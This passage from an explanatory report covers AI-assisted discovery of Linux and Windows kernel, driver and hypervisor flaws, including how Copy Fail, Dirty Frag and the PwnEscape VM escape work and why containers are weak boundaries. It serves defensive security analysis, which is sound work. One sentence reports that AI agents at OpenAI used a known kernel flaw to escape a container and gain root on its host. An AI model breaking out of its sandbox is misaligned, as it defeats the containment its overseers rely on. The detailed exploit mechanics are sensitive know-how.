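Even the older figure of 500 is hard to reconcile with the 100 CVEs a week that Kroah-Hartman gave for 2025. A release takes nine or ten weeks, so that rate would produce over 900 per release. The two figures must be based on different ways of counting CVEs, but the chart should still show the trend if the counting method is the same throughout.

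Both articles expected Linux 7.3 to pass 2,000 if the trend continued. It came out on 18 October with a record 18,765 changes, many of them AI-related fixes and cleanup, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. We can't tell from the number of changes how many CVEs the release fixed.

The increase mostly reflects more searching, since the kernel can't have become three times worse within a few releases. Many of the flaws are minor or in code that few people use. But even with much more searching, the flaws showed no sign of running out by Linux 7.2. Browser developers have also been fixing many flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* cites 423 security bugs fixed in an April release of Firefox and 1,072 bugs fixed in Chrome in June.

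Reports to the kernel's developers grew even faster than CVEs. According to TechSpot (2026), they rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to 2026, more than a tenfold increase. Duplicates and ordinary bugs probably account for much of the difference in growth, so counting reports would exaggerate how quickly people are finding new flaws.

### The claim that BPF has turned a corner

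The only sign of a decline comes from BPF, a part of the kernel that lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel after it has checked them. On 8 November, Torvalds said that BPF fixes were arriving faster than new reports, passing on a claim by BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* quotes Torvalds's view that "most other areas haven't reached that point yet".

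Linux networking clearly wasn't running out of flaws to fix in October. Its maintainers postponed more than 50 fixes to the next release and still had an unusually large batch to submit, according to Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel*.

No counts support the BPF claim yet. Linux Stans, a Linux news site, points out that the announcement contained none and that outsiders would struggle to produce their own. In October, kernel developers dropped the tag that identified AI-assisted patches, and only about 10% of the changes in Linux 7.3 had carried it.

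The claim is still plausible. Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, had been using AI to review BPF and networking patches for some time before March, and flaws that reviewers catch before a patch goes in never become bug reports. Many of Starovoitov's recent fixes also came with tests, which make the same bugs harder to reintroduce. But AI review can't be the whole explanation, since networking had it too and was still struggling.

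If fixes are outpacing reports, the backlog of known bugs is shrinking, but the number of unknown flaws could still be large. Reports might have slowed because people stopped sending them, or because current tools had found most of what they could and the next model will find more. OpenAI was also still sending its October findings in stages, so more reports were on the way.

Running the same model with the same budget on successive kernel releases would be a better test. If it found fewer flaws each time, developers would at least know that the number of flaws that model can find was falling. OpenAI's July and October runs can't provide this evidence, because the company changed the model between them.

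## Operating-system kernels and the containers that share them

All 948 of OpenAI's exploits gave an ordinary account on a Linux machine root access. The damage depends on who can run code under such an account and what else runs on the same kernel.

### How a kernel keeps programs apart

A kernel separates programs mainly by controlling their memory. The processor translates every address a program uses through a table that only the kernel can change. Two programs can both use address 1,000 and reach different physical memory, and neither can reach the other's private data. The kernel also gives each running program a user number, which it checks against a file's permissions when the program opens the file. The root user has the number 0 and passes nearly every check. A few programs run as root no matter who starts them. The program that changes passwords has to, because ordinary users can't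 write to the password file.

To save memory, the kernel shares what it safely can. When a program reads a file, the kernel loads the contents into an area called the page cache, and later readers use the same copy. This is safe only if nobody can change the copy without permission to change the file. If an attacker alters the cached copy of a program that runs as root, the altered version runs as root the next time anyone starts it. Dirty COW worked this way in 2016, and so did four of the best-known Linux flaws of spring 2026.

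The containers on a machine share the page cache as well as the kernel. The kernel often blocks some of a container's system calls, but the container's programs can still exploit any privilege-escalation flaw in the kernel code they can reach. Containers normally share a kernel in Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines. CNCF's *AI sandboxing is having its Kubernetes moment* (2026) calls this arrangement a "catastrophic single point of failure".

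### Copy Fail

The security company Theori published the first of the four flaws, Copy Fail, on 29 April. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces it to changes that kernel developers made in three different years:

- In 2011 they added a decryption routine for IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic. The routine has to rearrange parts of a packet's number to check that the packet is genuine, and it used the caller's output buffer as scratch space. This did no harm, because the only caller was the kernel's own network code.
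- In 2015 they let ordinary programs use such routines. A program could submit a file without copying it, by passing references to the file's pages in the page cache. Another change that year made the IPsec routine write four scratch bytes past the end of its output. Input and output were still in separate memory, so the bytes landed in the program's own buffer.
- In 2017 they tried to make decryption more efficient by using one list of memory for both input and output. The list began with the program's buffer, but its last part still referred to the page cache. The four scratch bytes now landed in the cached file.

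Any user could then change the cached copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. The decryption failed with an error, but the four bytes stayed in the cache. The file on disk never changed, so tools that check the disk for tampering would not have detected the attack.

To catch the problem in 2017, a reviewer would have had to know that one decryption routine wrote past the end of its output. The other standard routines of this kind didn't, but no documentation forbade it and nothing in the code prevented it. A fuzzer would probably have recorded nothing unusual either, because the bytes went into valid memory and the program received an ordinary error. As with OpenBSD's 27-year-old TCP flaw, each part looked safe on its own, and the problem came from combining them.

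Copy Fail was also easy to exploit. Dirty COW's exploits depended on lucky timing and sometimes crashed the machine. Theori's 732-byte script for Copy Fail did not depend on timing, and it worked unmodified on all four distributions the company tested: Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. Theori published the script with its announcement, 28 days after the fix entered the main kernel source.

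The idea behind the discovery came from Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori who had studied this part of the kernel for Google's kernelCTF programme. Lee suspected that passing cached pages to encryption code could cause trouble. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, was given this idea in a short prompt. It examined the kernel's encryption code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most severe flaw it reported.

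Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, says the AI system made the discovery "in ~1 hour with a single prompt". That is accurate but omits how much guidance the prompt contained. Theori's account of Lee's contribution is fairly credible, because Theori sells Xint Code and had a commercial reason to play his part down. The search assumption had relied on two kinds of scarce expert work, knowing where to look and reading all the code there, and in this case the tool did most of the reading.

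### The three that followed

Three related flaws became public over the next few weeks. To save time, the kernel often overwrites encrypted network data with the decrypted result. If the input is a cached page of a file, this changes the file for every program that reads it. The kernel should make a private copy first, but in all three cases some part of the network code did not.

| Flaw | Age when disclosed | Finder | AI's part | Systems affected | Public exploit |
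|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | About 9 years | Taeyang Lee, Theori | Searched the code after a human hint | Nearly all distributions since 2017 | 29 April, 28 days after the first fix |
| Dirty Frag | About 9 years | Hyunwoo Kim | None reported | Most major distributions | By 7 May, within 2 days of the first fix |
| Fragnesia | Unclear | William Bowling, Zellic | Helped find the flaw | Most major distributions | 13 May, before the main kernel had a fix |
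| DirtyDecrypt | Not reported | Zellic's V12 team | None reported | Fedora, Arch Linux, openSUSE Tumbleweed | May, after a fix in April |

According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Dirty Frag combines two flaws because neither is reliable enough alone. CERT/CC's *Local privilege escalation in Linux Kernel (Dirty Frag)* (2026) traces Dirty Frag to Linux 4.10, released in 2017. trackr.live's *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500)* lists six distributions on which the exploit gave root access.

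Kim had agreed to keep Dirty Frag secret while distributors prepared fixes. But on 5 May, developers added the fix for one of the two flaws to the kernel's public source code. According to The Hacker News (2026), a researcher who didn't know about the embargo read the change, worked out what it was for and published the details. Kim then released his own report two weeks early.

Fragnesia seems to have come from a fix for Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* quotes Kim's view that one of the Dirty Frag patches had "accidentally activated" it. The kernel marks pages that other programs may be using and, as Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* explains, treats unmarked pages as safe to write. The network code could lose the mark when it merged pieces of data. If the patch relied on that mark, it would have made an old, harmless omission dangerous.

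However, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* reports that Fragnesia affects every kernel released before 13 May. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's explanation, since most of those kernels never had the patch. Administrators needed a fix either way. On 13 May, James (2026) told the oss-security mailing list in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* that an exploit was public but the fix was not yet in Torvalds's version of the kernel.

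DirtyDecrypt affected fewer machines because only some distributions enable the code that contains it. Zellic reported it on 9 May, but the report was a duplicate and kernel developers had already fixed the flaw.

In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) presents Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia as flaws that AI tools can find "with just a prompt or two". The evidence supports a large role for AI in finding Copy Fail and some role in finding Fragnesia. Zellic may have used its AI tool on DirtyDecrypt too, but The Hacker News does not mention AI in the discovery of DirtyDecrypt or Dirty Frag. Once Copy Fail was public, a skilled person could also have searched by hand for the same mistake elsewhere.

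Fixing the code one place at a time didn't end the series of flaws. In July, developers improved the fix for the second half of Dirty Frag so that the kernel always copies the data into a separate buffer before decrypting it, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-64026* (2026) describes. Later in the year, the Zero Day Initiative accidentally made public a set of reports that included another flaw in the network code that gives root access, which Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* links to the Dirty Frag fix. The July change and the fix for Copy Fail are more promising than the earlier patches because they stop the affected code from decrypting data in place altogether.

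Other parts of the kernel had equally serious flaws. A single stray character in the firewall code reversed a check. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this flaw let an ordinary user become root and break out of a container.

GhostLock, a Linux kernel vulnerability that Nebula Security found with its AI platform VEGA, had been in the kernel since 2011. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that its exploit gave root access in about five seconds and worked 97% of the time. Administrators could block Copy Fail by switching off an interface that few programs need, but they couldn't switch off the code containing GhostLock because programs constantly use it to coordinate access to shared data.

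### Whether a container is still a security boundary

Later in 2026 Depthfirst, a company that sells AI security tools, declared that "Containers are no longer a security boundary". Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* summarises the company's reasons: containers share a kernel, distributors are slow to ship fixes, and AI models can write an exploit as soon as someone discloses a flaw. Depthfirst had itself disclosed a container escape in August, and the latest Ubuntu release still lacked a fix when the company issued its warning.

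The blog post *Do Containers Still Contain?* makes a more careful version of the argument. Security specialists always knew that containers were weaker than virtual machines, but they couldn't say by how much. Writing an exploit to break out of a container took a skilled professional's time, which kept such attacks rare. If AI tools can find the flaw and write the exploit, the weakness matters more, even though containers haven't changed.

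OpenAI advises treating an ordinary account on an unpatched machine as equivalent to root in "the near and medium term" when attackers have ample resources. Limiting this advice to unpatched machines may make it too mild, because OpenAI's October run attacked the latest kernel, and most of the flaws it exploited had no fix when the run ended. An attacker with a similar model could have taken over a fully updated machine. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also recommends adding further layers around a container, such as gVisor, which handles many of the container's system calls outside the host's kernel, or Firecracker, which runs the container in a small virtual machine.

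Kroah-Hartman was much less worried in May. When Vaughan-Nichols asked him whether Linux security problems were getting worse, he answered "Maybe?" and called the recent flaws very minor, because few systems have untrusted users any more. He saw no real increase in bug fixes, only a fashion for naming bugs and publishing exploits. But his own chart in August showed that the number of CVEs fixed per release had at least tripled since the 6.x series.

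His point about users is stronger. Universities once had hundreds of students on one Unix machine, while a typical server today has accounts only for its administrators and its own services. But an attacker doesn't need to be a legitimate user. Someone who breaks into a web server through a flaw in its application becomes an untrusted local user on that server. Microsoft's *Active attack* (2026) reported limited real-world attacks using Dirty Frag, and warned that intruders could use it after getting in through a remote login, a compromised website or a container.

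Many systems also run untrusted code on purpose. Build servers compile and test code that contributors submit, and some AI services execute code written by a model. Android gives each app its own user ID because the phone's owner can't be sure the app is safe, although it also blocks apps from using much of the kernel.

| Deployment | What a kernel privilege escalation adds | Whose view fits better |
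|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with one user | Malware that can already read the user's files can hide better and affect the whole system | Kroah-Hartman |
| Server or virtual machine with one tenant | A break-in through one program becomes control of that machine | Kroah-Hartman, if the machine holds little beyond that program's data |
| Container cluster for one company's software | A break-in to one application can spread to the others on the same machine | Depthfirst, if any application is open to the Internet |
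| Shared hosting, build servers for outside code, services that run AI-written code | Any customer or contributor may be able to take over everyone else's work | Depthfirst and OpenAI |

Help Net Security and Bugcrowd rank the risks in much the same order. Bugcrowd puts shared container clusters, shared build servers and AI code-execution sandboxes in the highest category for Copy Fail, and recommends moving them to gVisor or small virtual machines. It gives normal patching priority to machines used by only one customer.

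Kroah-Hartman is therefore right about most individual computers, but much of the world's shared computing belongs in the last two rows. SecurityWeek reports that in July, AI agents at OpenAI used a known kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root access on its host.

A container can still stop an attacker who has no kernel exploit, and its setup matters. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) tested Copy Fail on the kind of "rootless" container that the GNOME desktop project uses for its build servers, in which the root account inside corresponds to an ordinary account outside. The kernel blocked the exploit's attempt to gain privileges on the host.

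Even with that last step blocked, an attacker might still corrupt a file that programs outside the container use, because Copy Fail needs no privileges to alter the page cache. User namespaces, the feature behind rootless containers, also give ordinary users limited administrator powers. These let them reach kernel code that would otherwise be off limits, including the firewall code with the stray character. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* warns that sandboxes built on this feature may give attackers more to attack.

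How well containers protect customers from each other also depends on how often such flaws appear. Igor Seletskiy runs CloudLinux, which makes a version of Linux for web hosting companies. He told Vaughan-Nichols that the kernel used to have one or two privilege escalation flaws a year that affected many distributions, and that companies might now have to restart servers every week. A hosting company could treat one such flaw a year as an emergency. If there is one every week, some of its machines will nearly always be exposed, and separating customers by containers alone becomes hard to justify.

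### Windows, Apple's systems and the BSDs

The BSD systems are open source, like Linux, but their kernels are much smaller. AI models still found serious flaws in them, including the FreeBSD flaw that gave remote attackers root and a 23-year-old use-after-free error in OpenBSD. FreeBSD's containers, called jails, also share one kernel, so the argument about Linux containers applies to them.

The claims about commercial systems are harder to assess. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview produced privilege escalation exploits for Linux "and other operating systems", partly by bypassing address randomisation, but doesn't name the other systems. Im writes that Theori's researchers used Xint Code to find critical flaws in XNU, the kernel of macOS and iOS, but gives no details. Neither account identifies a flaw that Apple or Microsoft has confirmed, so they don't establish whether these kernels resist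 AI-driven vulnerability discovery better than Linux does. The Windows kernel would also be a better test than XNU of whether keeping source code secret protects a kernel, since Apple publishes much of XNU's code.

Torvalds expects keeping source code secret to help attackers. Vaughan-Nichols reports him saying that AI can reverse engineer closed software, and that closed source is worse off because "the AI can't help you fix those problems". He is right about outsiders, who can find a flaw in a Windows binary but can't send Microsoft a patch for the source. But Microsoft's own engineers have the source and can use AI to find and fix flaws. A closed system's security therefore depends on how much of this work the company does itself, while Linux also benefits from reports and patches from OpenAI, Theori and hundreds of others.

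Hardware protection could help more than secrecy. Since 2025, Apple has sold iPhones whose processors support memory tagging. The system gives each block of memory a small number, or tag, and stores the same tag in the pointers that programs use to reach the block. When a program releases the block, the system changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer matches and the processor blocks access through it. With 16 possible tags, a blind guess succeeds about once in 16 attempts, and a wrong guess can crash the phone. As with address randomisation, an attacker has to guess the tag on the victim's device unless a leak reveals it.

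Tagging should therefore make use-after-free errors like GhostLock much harder to exploit. It would do little against an error like Copy Fail, in which the kernel used a valid reference to write to memory that was still in use. The tags would match, so the processor would allow the write.

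## Device drivers and rarely used kernel code

In OpenAI's October run, the agents set aside 93% of the Linux kernel's code because ordinary users couldn't reach it or it mattered little for security. Much of that code was probably drivers, which make up much of the kernel's source because it needs one for nearly every kind of device it supports. Any one computer uses only a few of them.

Drivers run with the kernel's full privileges and get less testing than its core. Every Linux machine runs the code that allocates memory, but only machines with a particular network card run that card's driver. The card's manufacturer often writes the driver and may lose interest in it after it stops selling the card.

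People had reason not to worry much about flaws in device drivers and rarely used kernel code, because few experts would bother to look for them and most machines never ran the code. Now that AI can search it cheaply, the lack of expert attention offers less protection, but much of the code still never runs on most machines.

### The price of reading a driver

Nobody had ever audited most Windows drivers, according to ydinkin, in *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days*, who searched some of them with a colleague, Eyal Kraft. They collected 1,654 drivers and picked the 202 that looked riskiest. They had only the binaries, so the work went as follows:

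1. One AI agent made the decompiled code readable by working out what each function did and naming it.
2. Another chose the functions most worth checking.
3. A third looked in those functions for memory-safety errors.
4. Agents then tried to trigger the errors in a virtual machine. Some drivers won't start without their device, so the researchers used language models to imitate enough of the missing hardware.

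The agents reported 521 possible flaws in 158 drivers. The project cost about $600, or $3 per driver, so searching all 1,654 drivers would cost about $5,000.

The researchers confirmed and reported only 15 flaws by hand. They estimate that about 60% of the serious findings were false positives, mostly real bugs that would be impractical to exploit. The "100+" in the title is also an estimate, of how many of the 521 findings would let an ordinary user take control of the kernel. The project cost $40 per confirmed flaw, or less than $6 if there are over 100. These figures exclude the researchers' time, some of which went to discarding cases where an agent had crashed Windows in a different way from the one it reported. They used models older than Opus 4.6, so a newer model might do better.

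A second group analyzed drivers without running them, so it didn't need the hardware. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that read decompiled code and proposed flaws, which the researchers checked with symbolic execution. This technique treats a driver's input as an unknown and calculates whether any value could trigger the flaw. The agents found multiple flaws in Windows 10 and 11 drivers, including some of Microsoft's own.

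A flaw in one driver can also point to a similar flaw in another, because many drivers do similar jobs. SUSE's *CVE-2026-23172* describes a Linux modem driver that didn't check how many fragments a packet had before storing them. Someone found the error by comparing the code with a Wi-Fi driver where developers had already fixed the same mistake. The record credits static analysis and doesn't mention AI, but a language model can make such comparisons across thousands of drivers, more than anyone would compare by hand.

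### Whether an attacker can reach the code

A flaw matters only if an attacker can make the faulty code run. For a driver, this usually means that the installed kernel includes the code, the machine has the device or a software substitute for it, and the attacker has permission to use it.

A flaw that Anthropic reported in February 2026 illustrates the first two conditions. It was in the Linux file server's support for RDMA, a fast way of moving data between machines' memories. The server was supposed to use the smaller of its own message size limit, 1,364 bytes, and the size the client proposed. But it compared them as signed numbers, so it treated a proposal of about two billion bytes as negative and therefore smaller. The server then accepted huge messages into a small buffer.

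An attacker could trigger this flaw over the network without logging in, but Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV* notes that the kernel needed certain build options and either an RDMA device or software that imitates one. Most home computers have no reason to run such a server. Developers fixed the flaw within a week of the report.

Permissions can also rule out an attack. The STAR Labs researcher first triggered a bug through requests that require CAP_NET_ADMIN, the permission to manage the whole machine's network. Ordinary users don't have it, so the researcher considered that route infeasible.

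Code that is unreachable today may become reachable later. SMC-D is networking code for IBM's Z mainframes that lets virtual machines communicate through shared memory. Cybernews reports that it couldn't run on the x86 computers used in most offices and data centres, and that few people had examined it. Kernel developers then restructured it to work with different kinds of devices and added a virtual device called dibs_loopback, which let an x86 machine run the code by opening a connection to itself.

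The code had relied on the mainframe's hardware to keep writes inside the shared memory region. The side writing to the region supplies a position and a length. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail* (2026), the real hardware enforces the region's limits, but the virtual device copied the data without checking them. An attacker could therefore write past the end of the region into other kernel memory.

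An AI system built by the security company XBOW found this flaw, CVE-2026-72018, and did most of the work up to developing an exploit. XBOW thought human reviewers would have dismissed the error as too weak to matter, but the company's exploit needed only a 16-byte write to gain root. Developers fixed the flaw in July.

The attacker still needs CAP_NET_ADMIN for the whole machine, not just the limited version that users can get inside a user namespace. But OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, based on an attacker needing only low privileges. The same formula gives 6.7 if the attacker needs high privileges and everything else is unchanged.

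The greatest risk is from containers that are given the CAP_NET_ADMIN permission so their programs can manage networks. Malware in one of these containers could take over the host. Kroah-Hartman advises administrators never to give this permission to untrusted users, which would block this attack and others like it.

Other people were checking the same code that month. In syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), an AI agent working for an automated service that fuzzes the Linux kernel assessed a change to SMC, noted that the code was reachable through the loopback device, and recommended fuzzing it. *Networking for v7.2-rc6* lists a fix for a use-after-free error in the loopback device itself. Januscape, a hypervisor flaw, also came from old code, in a memory-management path.

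### Drivers that ordinary programs must use

Graphics drivers are much easier to reach, because ordinary programs need them to draw on the screen or run AI models. LevelBlue, a security company, points out that AI software with few privileges routinely passes complex data to NVIDIA's Windows driver, which runs in the kernel. A data centre that rents out graphics processors can't protect itself by denying customers access to the driver, because they need it to use the processors.

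AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its graphics driver that could let an attacker supply a false memory address and perhaps run code. AMD rated its severity 8.8 out of 10 and said an attacker needed only low privileges. The same bulletin covers a flaw in the firmware that decodes video, where AMD had left debugging code active. Both CVE numbers date from 2024, so recent AI searches probably did not find these flaws, but they show that widely used drivers have serious flaws for such searches to find.

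Some drivers come with every copy of Windows. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests AI systems on twelve parts of the Windows kernel that work under default settings without special hardware. One is a licensing driver that even sandboxed programs can reach, so a flaw in it could let a program escape the sandbox.

### Deleting old code from Linux

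Removing old kernel code prevents attacks on it, which is useful because developers can't always predict which old code a later change will expose. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 the developer Andrew Lunn proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of drivers for obsolete network cards. The cards came from 3Com, Novell, Fujitsu and others, according to TechSpot's *Linux may drop legacy network drivers*. Lunn mainly wanted to save maintainers' time, because people using AI and fuzzers kept reporting faults in drivers that might have no users.

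Thain (2026), in *Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*, objected that the drivers were small, mature and stable. He argued that AI could help fix the faults as well as find them, and that it made little sense to delete a driver over problems no user had noticed. His view of the fixes has some support. Kicinski (2026) wrote in May, in *Networking for v7.1-rc5*, that he had seen few if any cases in which fixing an AI-reported bug broke something for a real user. But if a driver has no users, a bad fix would also go unnoticed.

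Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, proposed a much larger set of deletions, which Torvalds merged for Linux 7.1. They totaled 138,161 lines, according to Slashdot. Kicinski wrote that old code needed "a dedicated owner" or had to be removed if developers were to survive the "LLM-pocalypse". Developers removed more code later in the year, including old SGI and IBM driver code in Linux 7.3.

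| Code | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ISDN | Digital telephone lines | Removed in 7.1, with a copy kept outside the kernel |
| Amateur radio | Sending data by radio | Removed in 7.1 |
| CAIF and parts of ATM | Old modem and telecom networks | Removed in 7.1 |
| Twelve drivers for old network cards | ISA and PCMCIA cards, mostly from the 1990s | Removed for 7.1, but one came back |
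| NFC | Short-range wireless, as in contactless cards | Kept, because someone offered to help |
| FreeVxFS | Reading disks from some old Unix systems | Removed after its maintainer said it mostly served as fodder for bug checkers |

The restored driver was for 3Com's 3c509 card. When another developer complained that users had too little time to object to the deletions, Torvalds (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, replied that it would be easy to restore any driver with actual users. He said he couldn't imagine anyone using a 3c509 outside a museum. Less than a month later, a volunteer offered to maintain its driver. Torvalds (2026), in *Networking for v7.1-rc5*, wrote that he wasn't unhappy about this, since it was the card he remembered most fondly.

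People who still use the other hardware have to keep an older kernel, which will eventually stop receiving fixes, or install the removed code themselves. This may affect only a few people. Kicinski found no sign in recent years' changes that anyone still used ISDN, although developers had earlier worried about users in parts of Germany. He believed most radio amateurs had already switched to software that runs outside the kernel.

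The deletions in Linux 7.1 amount to about 0.35% of the kernel's 40 million lines. Removing the driver for an old network card does little for the security of a machine without the card, since the driver wasn't running. Removing a network protocol can help more, because many Linux systems load a protocol's code automatically when a program requests it, even if the machine has no suitable hardware.

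TechSpot (2026) reports that the removed code had contained dozens of CVEs, and that the vast majority of documented kernel CVEs are low-priority or confined to obsolete drivers and features. The modem flaw that SUSE describes is harmless on a computer without that kind of modem, as long as nobody can plug one in. An administrator can often dismiss a driver CVE after checking which hardware and kernel modules a machine uses. But a later update can make the code reachable, as happened with SMC-D, so administrators may need to reassess flaws that were once safe to ignore.

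### Flawed signed drivers on Windows

On Windows, an attacker who already has administrator rights can install a genuine driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to run code in the kernel. Windows normally loads only drivers with a valid digital signature, but the signature identifies where a driver came from and doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Once running code in the kernel, the attacker can switch off security software that Windows protects even from administrators. Security specialists call this technique "bring your own vulnerable driver".

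The "bring your own vulnerable driver" (BYOVD) technique is common in ransomware attacks. Guardsix's *BYOVD how signed drivers become kernel level backdoors* cites a March 2026 count by the security company ESET of almost 90 tools for disabling security software. Of these, 54 used BYOVD, exploiting a total of 35 different drivers.

Microsoft's main countermeasure is a blocklist of drivers that Windows refuses to load. It has been on by default since Windows 11 version 22H2, but users can turn it off (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft warns that the list may not include every vulnerable driver, because blocking one can make a device malfunction or crash the machine. For the same reason, the list on most computers is shorter than the full one Microsoft publishes for organisations (Mondoo, *CVE-2022-50238*).

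The list can also be out of date. *Detect and Block Execution of Vulnerable Drivers*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says Microsoft updates it once or twice a year. Guardsix's *Emerging threats protection report* gives a newer figure of four times a year, with further updates through monthly Windows servicing. However often Microsoft updates the list, it will miss drivers whose flaws nobody has reported.

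A cheap search can find those drivers. An ordinary account can exploit most of the flaws that ydinkin reported if the driver is already installed. On other machines, someone with administrator rights could load the signed driver first. More than 90 days after the reports, only Fujitsu had issued a patch and a CVE, and none of the eight manufacturers had taken responsibility for telling Microsoft to block the flawed drivers. Microsoft couldn't block them all, because people need some of them to use a keyboard, webcam or graphics card.

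Attackers could also find new vulnerable drivers without AI. EURECOM's *Unveiling BYOVD threats* (2025) examined how drivers behaved when they ran and confirmed seven exploitable drivers that nobody had previously linked to bring-your-own-vulnerable-driver (BYOVD) attacks. One carried an old Microsoft signature and could turn off the check that keeps unsigned code out of the kernel.

Attackers probably already had enough drivers, since the 35 in ESET's count were enough for dozens of attack tools. AI searches may matter more as Microsoft blocks the known ones. Blocking a driver used to set attackers back because they had to find a replacement, but replacements are cheap to find at a few dollars per driver searched. Attackers still need administrator rights, and that requirement hinders those with only an ordinary account more than the blocklist does.

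## Hypervisors and the isolation of virtual machines

A hypervisor should contain even an attacker who has taken over a virtual machine's kernel through a flaw in a driver or elsewhere. In the public cloud, a customer usually has root on a rented virtual machine from the start.

The virtual machine boundary held against at least one of the kernel exploits of spring 2026. *Dirty Frag*, a post by a company that sells sandboxes built on small virtual machines, or microVMs, describes running the public exploit of the same name in two settings. In a container, the exploit gave an ordinary user root in under two seconds. In a microVM with an unpatched kernel and looser settings, it didn't get past the microVM. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but it is what one would expect, because the exploit attacks the kernel that handles its system calls, and inside a virtual machine that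 is the guest's own kernel.

### What a guest can reach

The virtual machine is the guest and the machine it runs on is the host. Most guest code runs directly on the processor. When the guest does something that needs the hypervisor, the processor pauses it and switches to code on the host. Every such request is input that a hostile guest can choose. On KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, three kinds of host code handle most of it:

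- **Memory management.** The guest's kernel keeps a table that translates its programs' addresses into what look like physical addresses. The hypervisor keeps a second table that translates those into real memory. The guest can change the first table as it likes, but should have no influence over where the second one leads.
- **Virtual devices.** A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the guest's disk, network card and other hardware. QEMU, the usual monitor for KVM, can imitate a long list of devices. Amazon's Firecracker offers only a few, mostly of a simple type called virtio that engineers designed for virtual machines.
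- **Other host services.** A packet that leaves the guest's virtual network card often goes into the host kernel's ordinary network code, which also serves programs that have nothing to do with virtual machines.

People who break out of virtual machines for prizes choose among much the same targets. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes a winning escape from a major hypervisor. The team considered device emulation, the host side of virtio, and nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). They chose device emulation because it handles the most attacker-controlled input relative to its amount of code.

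### PwnEscape

The best-documented escape of 2026 that involved AI went through the host's network code. The hosting company Vercel runs customers' code on whole servers rented from Amazon. Each customer sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel and a container inside. Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary and assumes the code in it is fully hostile. From 18 August to 1 September, it offered up to $1 million in rewards, with a maximum of $50,000 per report. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai won the maximum for a flaw he named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

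The flaw concerns checksums, which let the receiver of a packet detect damage. A guest can leave the calculation to the host and attach instructions that specify where to write the result. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains what went wrong:

1. The guest sends a packet of 28 bytes, of which the first 20 are the header. The host checks the header and accepts it.
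2. Later, the host calculates the checksum and writes it where the guest's instructions specify. It didn't check that this place was outside the header, so the write could change the field that records the header's length, from 20 bytes to 60.
3. The next piece of code reads the new length and copies 60 bytes. The packet has only 28, so the other 32 come from neighbouring memory on the host and go out with the packet.

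Yibelo wrote in his report, which iTnews quotes, "Different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet." The instructions are harmless when the host's own kernel writes them. As with Copy Fail, the danger came from combining a reasonable shortcut with data from someone the kernel shouldn't trust. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the error to a Linux version from 2008.

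Neither KVM nor Firecracker contained the mistake. A perfect review of both would have missed it.

### What the researchers demonstrated, and where

The researchers read host memory on Vercel's production servers. Each packet exposed about 32 bytes, enough to hold a common type of encryption key, and a guest could repeat the read. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that they took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, an early article, cited a bounty notice that described reading, changing and running code across customers' machines, which is more than Vercel confirmed on its production system.

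In the laboratory, the researchers used the leak to work out the layout of the host's memory. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, a Spanish-language summary of their report, they then made controlled 64-byte writes to that memory. Finally, they redirected the Firecracker process to a function of their choice, which ran as root and printed a message as proof.

The researchers ran Firecracker without its jailer, the tool that production systems should use to confine it. iximiuz Labs' *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* explains that the jailer limits the files, system calls and resources available to the process, so an attacker who takes over Firecracker can do less damage. iTnews rightly treats the jailer's absence as a weakness in the demonstration. But the host's kernel enforces the jailer's limits, and the researchers could already write to that kernel's memory, so they might have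 been able to remove the limits first, although they didn't show this.

Amazon said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected. This is consistent with the leak on Vercel's servers, because a customer who rents a whole EC2 machine runs their own host kernel on it. iTnews gives no technical reason why the services were unaffected. For EC2, the reason may be that Amazon's newer servers handle customers' network traffic on separate cards, outside any general-purpose kernel.

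The Linux kernel's CVE team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. That requirement hardly matters in a public cloud, where customers already have those privileges. It matters more when an intruder has broken into one program on somebody else's virtual machine.

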